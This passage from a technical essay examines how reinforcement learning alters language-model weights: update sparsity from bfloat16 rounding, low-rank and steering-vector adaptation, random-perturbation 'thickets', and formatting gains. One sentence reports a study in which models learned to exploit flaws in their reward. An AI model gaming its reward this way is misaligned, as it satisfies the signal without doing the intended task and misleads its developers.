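RL's Razor is still compatible with narrowing, because a policy can stay close to the base model while losing most of its variety. A policy that gives answer A every time is 1.20 nats from the base model, only 0.29 more than the nearest perfect policy. A policy that always copies a teacher's correct answer is 13.8 nats away if the base model would produce that answer once in a million samples. Reinforcement learning can therefore end much closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does,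 as Shenfeld and colleagues measured, even if it does not reach the closest perfect policy, which their theorem predicts it will. They also measured forgetting on other tasks, whereas narrowing concerns repeated answers to the same prompt.

A model can lose other abilities even when its divergence on the new task is small. In the Alice and Bob experiment, the model went from answering as Alice half the time to doing so almost always. That shift is only about 0.69 nats by the theorem's measure, yet accuracy on the other label fell to zero. This case is extreme because one choice of character governed both labels. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain how a larger shift on a new task disrupts earlier knowledge inside the network.

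## Are the weight updates really sparse?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten publicly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the stored weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The ten models were trained with seven algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. Four of the seven, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), learn from a fixed set of better and worse answers instead of sampling new ones.

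The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of entries changed in nearly every weight matrix. Only the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale signals between layers, hardly changed. The updates also stayed sparse over long training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps.

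In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the change to each matrix also had, on average, more than 99% of the highest possible rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. A change can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 0.1% non-zero entries, but its rank is 1,000. LoRA, by contrast, can change every entry but keeps the rank of the change low.

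Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Later researchers confirmed that many stored values do not change, but they attributed much of the effect to the number format used to store the weights.

### What counts as an unchanged weight

To measure update sparsity, we need a rule for when a weight counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues used a fixed tolerance, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that this rule ignores the size of the weight. For example, it counts a weight as unchanged even if the weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002.

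The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format whose values are closer together near zero. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 10^−5 apart, so the fixed tolerance misses some real changes. Zhu and colleagues instead use a relative tolerance of 0.1%. Any two different bfloat16 values differ by more than that, so their rule amounts to an exact comparison.

The two rules give very different results for DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, small models trained with GRPO on mathematics and code respectively. Using the fixed tolerance, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Sparsity Curse*) found 77% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70% in DeepCoder. Using the exact comparison, Zhu and colleagues found 54% and 46%.

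Across all their models, Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. Some of their results were:

| Starting model | Training | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting fine-tuned model | GRPO, mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
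| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, mathematics | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, mixed tasks, over 3,000 steps | 38.4% |

So reinforcement learning still usually changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning under the stricter measurement, but the claim that it changes only 5% to 30% of them is wrong. The long ProRL run changed more than 60%. With the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues also found exceptions to the usual pattern, with 60% of the weights unchanged in one supervised model and only 47% unchanged in one model trained by reinforcement learning.

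### How rounding hides small changes

Most developers train language models with an optimiser called Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient stays about the same from step to step, this ratio is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so Adam moves the weight by about the learning rate at each step. A typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is 3 × 10^−6.

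A bfloat16 number has 7 bits of mantissa, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are 1/8192, or about 0.00012, apart. Rounding returns the old value unless the weight has moved at least half of that gap, about 0.00006. A single step of 0.000003 is about 20 times smaller than that, so it leaves the stored weight unchanged.

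*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that rounding removes changes smaller than about |w|/256, where |w| is the size of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is 0.000078, and reaching it takes about 26 steps in the same direction. The half-gap calculation gives about 20 steps. The two results differ because 1/256 is only an approximate ratio.

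Whether the hidden changes are lost depends on how the training program stores the weights. If it stores them only in bfloat16, rounding discards each small update, and the weight stays at 0.02 however many steps push it the same way. In mixed-precision training, which is more common, the optimiser also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight. Small updates accumulate in the master copy, and the model computes with a version rounded to bfloat16. After about 20 steps in one direction, the rounded weight moves to the next value that bfloat16 can represent.

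Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO for 400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10^−6. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the weights' bfloat16 values did not change. The sparsity therefore arises after the gradient calculation.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. A step of 3 × 10^−6 covers about 2.5% of the gap between neighbouring values near 0.02. If the master weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, about 2.5% of them cross one at each step. Miahi and Belilovsky use the sizes of real weights to predict that 95% to 98% of values will stay the same. The measured figure is probably higher because gradients often change sign, which makes Adam's steps smaller than the learning rate.

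This is useful in large training systems, where one group of computers updates the weights and another generates responses, so the new weights have to be sent from the first group to the second. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the bfloat16 values that had changed, which cut each transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes. The receiving computers still ended up with exactly the same weights.

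If rounding causes the sparsity, a finer number format should remove it. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit format and got models with the same performance and no sparsity. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit values are about 2 × 10^−9 apart, so a step of 3 × 10^−6 is more than a thousand times the gap. Zhu and colleagues instead raised the learning rate so that more updates would exceed the rounding threshold, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

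The 32-bit result also weakens a proposed link between sparsity and forgetting. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might preserve a model's earlier abilities because it updates far fewer weights. But the 32-bit models performed the same even though their weights changed throughout. This fits RL's Razor, in which Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting by changes in the output distribution instead of the weights.

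### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran an experiment that seems to show the subnetwork is real. They recorded which weights a full training run changed, then retrained the starting model on the same data with the same settings, updating only those weights. They did this for DPO and PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps.

The partly frozen models performed at least as well as the fully trained ones. With PRIME, the partly frozen model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained model, a difference small enough to be chance. Within a tolerance of 10^−5, 94.0% of the final weights matched those of the fully trained model for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Within 10^−4, all of them matched.

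Rounding makes these results less surprising. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 72% of the weights in the PRIME run never changed, and another 8% changed but returned to their starting values. If a model computes in bfloat16, a weight whose bfloat16 value never changes has the same effect on its outputs as a frozen weight. Freezing the 72% therefore makes almost no difference, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of freezing the other 8%.

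The matching percentages need a similar correction, because the frozen weights match by construction. If about 80% of the weights in PRIME match for that reason, only about half of the other 20% match within 10^−5. The experiment also cannot identify a useful subnetwork in advance, because the list of weights to train comes from a completed full run.

Two months later, Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reported the same retraining result for the same two algorithms. It also lists the same seven algorithms and the same division of PRIME's weights into 20% changed, 8% changed and restored, and 72% never changed. The paper repeats the earlier claims so closely that it is not good evidence of independent replication.

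### Why many weights stay unchanged over a whole run

Rounding explains why one step changes so few stored values, but it does not fully explain why most of them can be unchanged after hundreds of steps, at least when the optimiser keeps a 32-bit master copy. A weight of 0.02 that moved by 3 × 10^−6 in the same direction at every step would be about ten bfloat16 values away after 400 steps. Weights that end where they started must have moved back and forth or taken much smaller steps.

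The measurements by Miahi and Belilovsky suggest that weights often move back and forth. About 1% of the stored values change in each step, but fewer than 2% differ after eight steps. If different weights changed each time and kept their new values, about 8% would differ.

If each step moved a weight up or down at random, its typical distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps. After 400 steps of 0.000003, that distance would be 20 × 0.000003, or 0.00006, which is half the gap between representable values near 0.02. About 69% of weights near 0.02 would still round to their starting value and so appear unchanged. After 3,000 steps, about 29% would.

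These percentages are similar to many of the measured ones, even though the calculation assumes nothing special about any part of the network. It is only a rough estimate, because real weights vary in size and real gradients are not purely random. It also fails for some runs. At this learning rate, it predicts that 18% of weights would be unchanged after 8,000 steps, compared with the 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

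The learning rate may explain part of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky note that developers usually use smaller rates for reinforcement learning because large policy updates make it unstable. In their runs, rates above about 5 × 10^−6 destabilised training. A weight of 0.02 reaches the rounding boundary in about 20 steps at a rate of 3 × 10^−6, and in about two steps at ten times that rate.

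Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the training data. They found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7%. A KL penalty and gradient clipping made little difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged when they used both and 68.8% when they used neither.

Their intuition is that a model needs little updating on responses it already finds likely. But Adam largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so small gradients do not by themselves produce small steps. The data might instead matter because unfamiliar answers push a weight in the same direction for many steps, while a model's own samples push it back and forth. One could test this by comparing the two kinds of data at equal learning rates and measuring how often each weight changes direction.

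### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but they argue that it cannot be the only cause. Their training software keeps the optimiser's state and accumulated gradients in 32 bits, so a weight whose updates keep going in the same direction should eventually change. They also found that the visible changes form stripes along particular rows and columns of the weight matrices, and that runs with different data and algorithms produced similar stripes. They explain where the changes occur with a theory of three "gates".

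The KL anchor gate limits the size of each step. Because the model learns from its own samples, one update should leave the new policy close to the old one. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the two policies is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the policy responds to changes in the weights. If every direction in which the weights move has a sensitivity of at least μ, a step with divergence at most K can have length at most about √(2K/μ). Zhu and colleagues show that PPO's clipping rule has a similar effect when there is no KL penalty.

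This bound allows very large steps if some directions barely affect the policy, because μ is then close to zero. A small enough supervised step also changes the policy only slightly, so a limit on one step does not by itself distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised training.

The geometry gate concerns the direction of the step. A weight matrix can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The principal directions are those with the largest singular values. Zhu and colleagues argue that changes along these directions would disturb a pretrained model's behaviour most, so updates that change the policy only slightly should lie mostly along other directions, which they call off-principal.

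Their main theorem here limits how far the principal directions can rotate. For the k strongest directions, it gives

sin(angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update and γ is the gap between the kth and (k+1)th singular values of the original matrix. If the gap is 2 and the update has size 0.1, the rotation is at most about 3 degrees. The same kind of argument shows that the singular values change little.

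These results prove that any small update preserves the principal directions. The evidence that reinforcement learning avoids those directions comes from measurements, not from these proofs.

The precision gate is the rounding effect. In the theory, reinforcement learning changes some parts of the network only slightly, and rounding to bfloat16 hides those changes, so updates that are merely uneven across the network look sparse.

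### Does geometry add anything to rounding?

Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models and found that the principal directions rotated much less under RLVR than under supervised fine-tuning. In one comparison, the two kinds of training had produced similar accuracy in mathematics. But by the paper's theorem, a smaller update allows less rotation whatever its direction. Showing that the direction matters would require comparing updates of equal size.

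They also rebuilt each weight matrix using only its strongest directions and called the rebuilt matrix's largest entries by magnitude principal weights. RLVR changed fewer principal weights and more of the smallest weights than expected by chance.

Rounding would produce at least some of this pattern. Principal weights are likely to be large, and a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, the set's overlap with the changed weights fell further. That fits their theory, but rounding would also produce it.

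A more direct test altered the geometry of the weights without altering the model's behaviour. It rotated some of the weight matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in a way that cancels out in the layer's output, and it also reordered the attention heads in one of those layers. In those two layers, the positions of the weights that training changed overlapped with the positions in a normal run only as much as chance would predict. The overlap stayed high in the other layers.

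This shows that the positions depend on how the base model's weights are arranged. It does not isolate the effect of the principal directions, because a rotation also changes the size of individual weights. A small weight, which is easy to change visibly, may become large after the rotation. The overlap would therefore fall even if rounding alone determined which changes are visible.

The best evidence for the geometric explanation comes from experiments that freeze some of the weights before training. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which only the principal half of the weights could change. The policy moved away from the base model slowly, and training went worse than with any other choice of weights they tried. When they trained only the weights that were either small or not principal, about 70% of the total, the run closely followed one that trained all the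 weights.

Rounding may contribute even here. Updates to large weights take longer to change the bfloat16 values that the model uses to compute its answers, so training only those weights should be slower. Repeating the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of the disadvantage remains.

### Shared positions and unrelated directions

If the base model determines which weights visibly change, separate runs should change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from one base with different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in at least one, a measure called the Jaccard overlap. In the query matrix of one middle layer, the average overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The other matrices in that layer gave similar results.

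The chance level is high because each run changed so much of the matrix. If the runs changed equal shares, a chance overlap of 0.43 means that each changed about 60% of the matrix. An overlap of 0.58 then means that both runs changed the same 44% or so, compared with 36% by chance. The sets of changed positions are therefore related but far from identical.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a larger gap between observed and chance overlap when they compared two DPO runs with different random seeds. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, against 36.7% by chance. This still does not require a special subnetwork. If half of the weights had a 66% chance of visibly changing and the other half had a 7% chance, independently in each run, the overlap would be about 60%. Differences in weight size could produce such a split, since rounding hides more of the changes to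 large weights.

Two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues compared the directions of updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models and one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the updates were nearly at right angles in almost every layer.

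The counts for the 7-billion-parameter pair show how this can happen even when two runs change many of the same weights. One run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other changed 23.3%. If the positions were unrelated, about 3.3% of the weights would have changed in both runs, but 11.5% did. Of these shared changes, 49% went in opposite directions, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity adds up the products of the two runs' changes, so changes in the same direction and changes in opposite directions cancel. A base model could therefore influence which weights visibly change without determining whether they go up or down.

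Two runs can learn the same thing and still have nearly orthogonal updates. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. Suppose 5% of each update's squared length comes from a common change that improves the answers, and the rest is independent noise. The cosine similarity is then only about 0.05.

The directions of the changes are sometimes related too. The weights that changed in both DeepScaleR and DeepCoder make up 18.45% of the total, compared with about 7% expected by chance, and about 90% of them moved in the same direction. The same lead developers worked on both models, so similar training methods may partly explain this.

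Wu and colleagues interpret orthogonal updates as separate shortcuts to the same skill, and argue that this makes the models hard to combine. When they averaged the weights of the 7-billion-parameter pair, the resulting model scored 63% on the MATH benchmark, below both models in the pair (73% and 80%) and their base model (71%). Averaging two supervised models gave 72%, slightly above the better of the two.

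Orthogonality alone does not explain why the average was worse than the base model. If accuracy rose in proportion to the weight changes, adding half of each update should have kept part of each improvement. The scores may also partly reflect how the models format their answers. In the same evaluation, DeepCoder got 57% on MATH but less than 5% on GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems.

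## How can a small change in the weights change behaviour so much?

A language model writes a long answer one token at a time, so a small improvement in its choices compounds. Suppose a solution has 200 steps that must all be right, and the model gets each step wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others. It succeeds with probability 0.99^200, or 13%. If training cuts the error rate to 0.1%, it succeeds 82% of the time. A comparison of single steps would show almost no difference, because accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.9%.

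The success rate is roughly exp(−n · e), where n is the number of steps and e is the error rate per step, so the effect of lowering the error rate depends on the length of the solution. Reducing e from 1% to 0.1% raises success on a ten-step solution only from 90% to 99%. The KL divergence between the policies with these two error rates is about 0.0067 nats per step, or 1.35 nats for a 200-step answer.

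In practice, errors depend on each other and are concentrated in some steps. A model can correct an earlier mistake, and if nearly all its failures come from one hard step, improving the others barely helps. But early choices can have a large effect, because the model conditions each token on everything before it. Suppose the opening words determine which of two methods the model uses, and the methods work 80% and 20% of the time. Raising the probability of the better method from 10% to 90% increases the success rate from 26% to 74%, even though only the probabilities of the opening words have changed.

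Small weight changes can also add up within a single token choice. The model computes a logit for each candidate token by multiplying each of thousands of activations by a weight and adding the products. If there are 4,096 activations of size about 1, and each weight moves by 0.0005 in the direction that raises the sum, the logit rises by about 2. This multiplies the token's odds by nearly eight, close to the factor of about ten needed to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Random changes of the same size would typically move the logit by only 0.03.

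### How few directions training needs

The coordinated change in this example responds to one pattern in the activations and pushes the output in one direction, so as a matrix it has rank 1. LoRA can restrict training to changes of this kind. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA at different ranks with training all the weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training, even at rank 1. With Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems, the training curves were almost identical across ranks, and models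 trained with LoRA and models trained in full both learned to backtrack and check their work.

A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B still has 3 million trainable weights, or about 0.04% of the model's total. LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward (MLP) layers, even with about the same number of trainable weights. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank LoRA learned more slowly once it ran out of capacity. The researchers had expected reinforcement learning to need less capacity because each reward carries little information.

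These results suggest that low-rank changes to the weights can be enough, although Mukherjee and colleagues found that full training usually produces changes of nearly full rank. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different singular-value structures, even when they reach equal accuracy.

One direction can also produce most of the effect of a full-rank change, because rank counts every non-zero direction, however weak. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights with reinforcement learning, then kept only the strongest direction of the change to each matrix and rescaled it to the size of the whole change. The resulting models had on average 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Models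 trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation (learning from another model's outputs) needed many more directions.

The 99% is a ratio of accuracies, so it overstates the share of the improvement that the reduced models kept. If a base model scored 60% and the trained model 80%, a reduced model at 79.2% would have 99% of the trained accuracy but 96% of the gain. Because of the rescaling, the experiment also shows only that the direction is useful when amplified, not that it accounted for 99% of the effect at its original strength.

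Cai and colleagues also report that the strongest direction changes almost linearly as accuracy rises, with an average R² of 0.91. That fit is weak evidence because the regression has thousands of inputs for each checkpoint. Their stronger evidence is an experiment that used early checkpoints to predict the final change in the weights, which let them stop training up to 2.5 times sooner while keeping more than 96% of the final performance. The direction is less stable in some runs. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the dominant directions at steps 20 and 80 and reports much more drift when the model learned to exploit flaws in its reward.

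### Training one vector per layer

An even smaller intervention trains only steering vectors and leaves every weight matrix unchanged. Each layer of a model passes a hidden state to the next layer, which is a list of a few thousand numbers for each token. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the hidden state. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one such vector per layer by reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to about 131,000 trainable numbers.

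They compared steering vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full training. When they trained and tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Before training | Steering vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
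| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

In the last three rows, the vectors gave between 80% and 92% of the gain from full training. In the first row they did better than full training, probably because the full run used poor settings, since Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range. On the easier GSM8K problems, three of the four models trained with vectors scored five to seven points below full training.

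In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained a vector at one layer at a time to test each vector's effect. A vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. No further layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To".

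Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, so that the untrained model's answer started with that word, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points. That is about 75% of the gain from the last-layer vector and more than a third of the gain from full training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", and the last-layer vector produced only a modest part of the gain from full training.

Vectors at other layers worked differently. The one at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model acted mainly through the last feed-forward layer and promoted words such as "calculations" over words such as "solution", which may keep the model from concluding too early. Under ordinary sampling, no single vector matched a full set of vectors. Some sets also worked in related models. Vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain that the instruction-tuned version got from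 its own vectors, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

### A push that is the same for every input

Steering vectors are constant by design, while LoRA can change the hidden state differently for each input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked how much LoRA uses this freedom. If z(x) is the hidden state that reaches a weight matrix on input x, μ is the average hidden state over many inputs, and ΔW is the change LoRA makes to the matrix, then LoRA adds

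ΔW · z(x) = ΔW · μ + ΔW · (z(x) − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and the second varies around zero. The researchers trained LoRAs on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks in 18 language models, then kept one term and removed the other. The shared term alone preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy. When they removed the shared term, 61%, 75% or 84% of the gain remained, depending on how they removed it. The shared term is therefore enough for most of the gain, but in many cases it isn't necessary.

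They also measured how similarly LoRA moved the hidden states of different inputs. The average cosine similarity between an input's change and the shared change was 0.91, but a LoRA with random weights scored 0.84. Hidden states have a large common component, so almost any fixed matrix will move them in similar directions. The experiments that removed one of the terms are better evidence.

Gröger and colleagues then trained the shared push directly, as one vector per layer. Average accuracy over the 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% before training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had about 43,000 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. A constant vector can have different effects on different inputs because later layers combine it with a hidden state that varies with the input. For example, the same push could make a model answer in French, while the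 frozen network still determines the content of each answer.

They interpret this as evidence that pretraining creates the ability and adaptation only activates it. To test this, they taught models two arbitrary rules that pretraining could not have supplied, a letter cipher and a lookup table. Here the shared term of LoRA preserved 74% of the gain and the varying term 26%. The shared term did less well than on other behaviours, as they expected, but 74% is still a large share for a rule the model had never seen. Vectors trained directly on these rules also did as well as LoRA. A constant vector can therefore carry some new information. This weakens both groups' argument that the success of a constant vector shows the ability was already there.

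Better evidence comes from pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Gröger and colleagues tried to make each checkpoint write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA worked for at least 40 of the scripts, and constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. The constant vectors relied on something the model had not yet learned at the earlier checkpoint, while LoRA could learn it from the adaptation data.

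All this adaptation was supervised, so applying the result to reinforcement learning is an inference. It is plausible because Sinii and colleagues got most of the gain by training constant vectors on reward, although these vectors usually fell short of full training. The length of the answers also differs. On six of the supervised tasks, LoRA kept 83% of its gain when switched on only while the model read the question, and 12% when switched on only while the model wrote the answer. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens does most of its computation while writing, and a constant vector might be less adequate there.

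### Random changes that seem to help

If a simple change is enough to improve a model, random search might find one. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested each altered model on several tasks. The share of altered models that beat the original rose steadily with model size, though a change that helped with one task often hurt another. Gan and Isola concluded that large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts, while good solutions are rare near small models.

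RandOpt is a training method that tries up to 5,000 random changes to a pretrained model's weights, keeps the 50 changed models that score best on a small set of examples, and has them vote on each new answer. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, although it has to run 50 models to answer one question. In a toy experiment, small changes to the weights could produce useful variants of a small network that had learned to continue many kinds of curve, but not of an untrained network or one that had learned only straight lines.

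The random changes are small compared with the weights but large compared with the changes made by reinforcement learning. In the measurements of how common improvements are, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.005. By the earlier random-walk estimate, 400 steps of reinforcement learning would move a weight by about 0.00006, about 80 times less.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then showed that nearly the same ones appear without changing any weights. They froze the model and added a random number to the logit of each token in the vocabulary, using the same numbers at every step and for every question. They drew 1,000 such sets of numbers, kept the best 50 and took a vote. They also tried a plain majority vote over 50 ordinary samples, with no selection. On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the accuracies were:

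| Task | Original model | Random weights, 5,000 tries | Random logit biases, 1,000 tries | Plain majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzle) | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
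| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

Voting explains much of the improvement. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its samples and spreads the rest over many different wrong answers, a vote among 50 samples will nearly always pick the right answer, even though each sample is still right only 40% of the time. Selection adds more on tasks where the model is weak, because it removes bad models from the vote. It can also favour models that use a poor strategy. On the chemistry task, for example, the biased models gained partly by giving the most common answer more often.

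With equal numbers of tries, Dufour and colleagues found no significant difference between random weights and random logits in 22 of 28 comparisons. Each method did better in three of the other six. They say that useful structure may still exist near pretrained weights, but that these gains do not require it. The thicket experiments are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning works by finding nearby experts.

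Gröger and colleagues offer some evidence for a modest version of the thicket idea. They repeated the random search but scored each altered model alone, which rules out voting as the cause. On GSM8K, they found changes for 12 of their 18 models that still helped on new problems. They also searched for changes that would produce other behaviours, such as answering in a given language. The search succeeded more often for behaviours that a wide range of constant vectors could produce, but it succeeded in only 17% of cases even for the quarter of behaviours with the widest range.

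### How much of the gain is formatting

Some of the starting scores in these experiments may understate what the models could already do. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 0.6% on GSM8K before training and 74% with steering vectors. The reward required the answer inside a particular box command, so the untrained model may have solved many problems without getting credit. Gan and Isola likewise attribute part of their gains to better formatting.

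In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect inside a network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as arithmetic operators. They trained one dictionary on the base model and its later checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout training.

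Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was analysed at 13 points during GRPO training on mathematics. Most of the change involved about ten features. The change was more than four times as large near the output as in an early layer. The features that grew stronger marked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps, while features for the people, objects and units in the problems grew weaker.

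The researchers scored every answer strictly, counting it only if it was correct and in the required wrapper, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any form. Short training raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and wrapper use from 9% to 53%, but lenient accuracy changed much less. The researchers then added the strengthened features to the hidden states of the untrained model. Its strict accuracy rose to 19.2% and its wrapper use to 60%, so the features were enough to reproduce the effect of short training.

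Longer training improved the reasoning too. After 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy reached the same 40.8% because nearly every answer now had the wrapper. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests a test set of 120 problems. The lenient gain would then be 13 problems, which is less than two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

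Du and colleagues studied a small model and mostly analysed a layer close to the output, where features naturally correspond to tokens. A change in reasoning spread over many earlier layers would be harder to detect this way. Formatting and reasoning are also hard to separate completely. Starting a new line for each step changes how an answer looks, but it may also help the model calculate, as the gain from a single "To" or "Step" suggests. A jump in strict accuracy early in training can therefore mean that the model has learned to give its answers in the required format.

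### The linearised view

When the weights change little, we can approximate the network by a much simpler one. Write f(θ) for one logit as a function of all the weights θ, and let θ0 be the weights of the base model. For a small change Δ,

f(θ0 + Δ) ≈ f(θ0) + ∇f(θ0) · Δ

This linear approximation treats each weight's effect as fixed and adds the effects up, ignoring interactions between weights. Suppose a network multiplies together thirty weights, all equal to 1. Raising each weight by 0.1% makes the product 1.0304, and the approximation gives 1.0300. Raising each by 10% makes the product 17.4, but the approximation gives only 4. The approximation therefore works for small enough changes, but in a deep network it can quickly become inaccurate as the changes grow.

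In the linear range, a step that raises a logit in context x′ changes the same logit in context x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where both gradients are taken at θ0. This function is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how far training in one context carries over to another. If it stays fixed, the base model determines how learning will generalise before any training happens. The network then behaves like the softmax linear policies in the theory of Huang and colleagues, with the gradients as the fixed features, although their proofs also need the reward to be linear in those features.

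Only the logits are linear in this approximation. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A logit change of 0.01 in favour of the chosen token makes that token at most about 1% more likely, but the same change at each of 1,000 tokens can make the whole response up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. A large change in behaviour is therefore not evidence that the linear approximation has failed.

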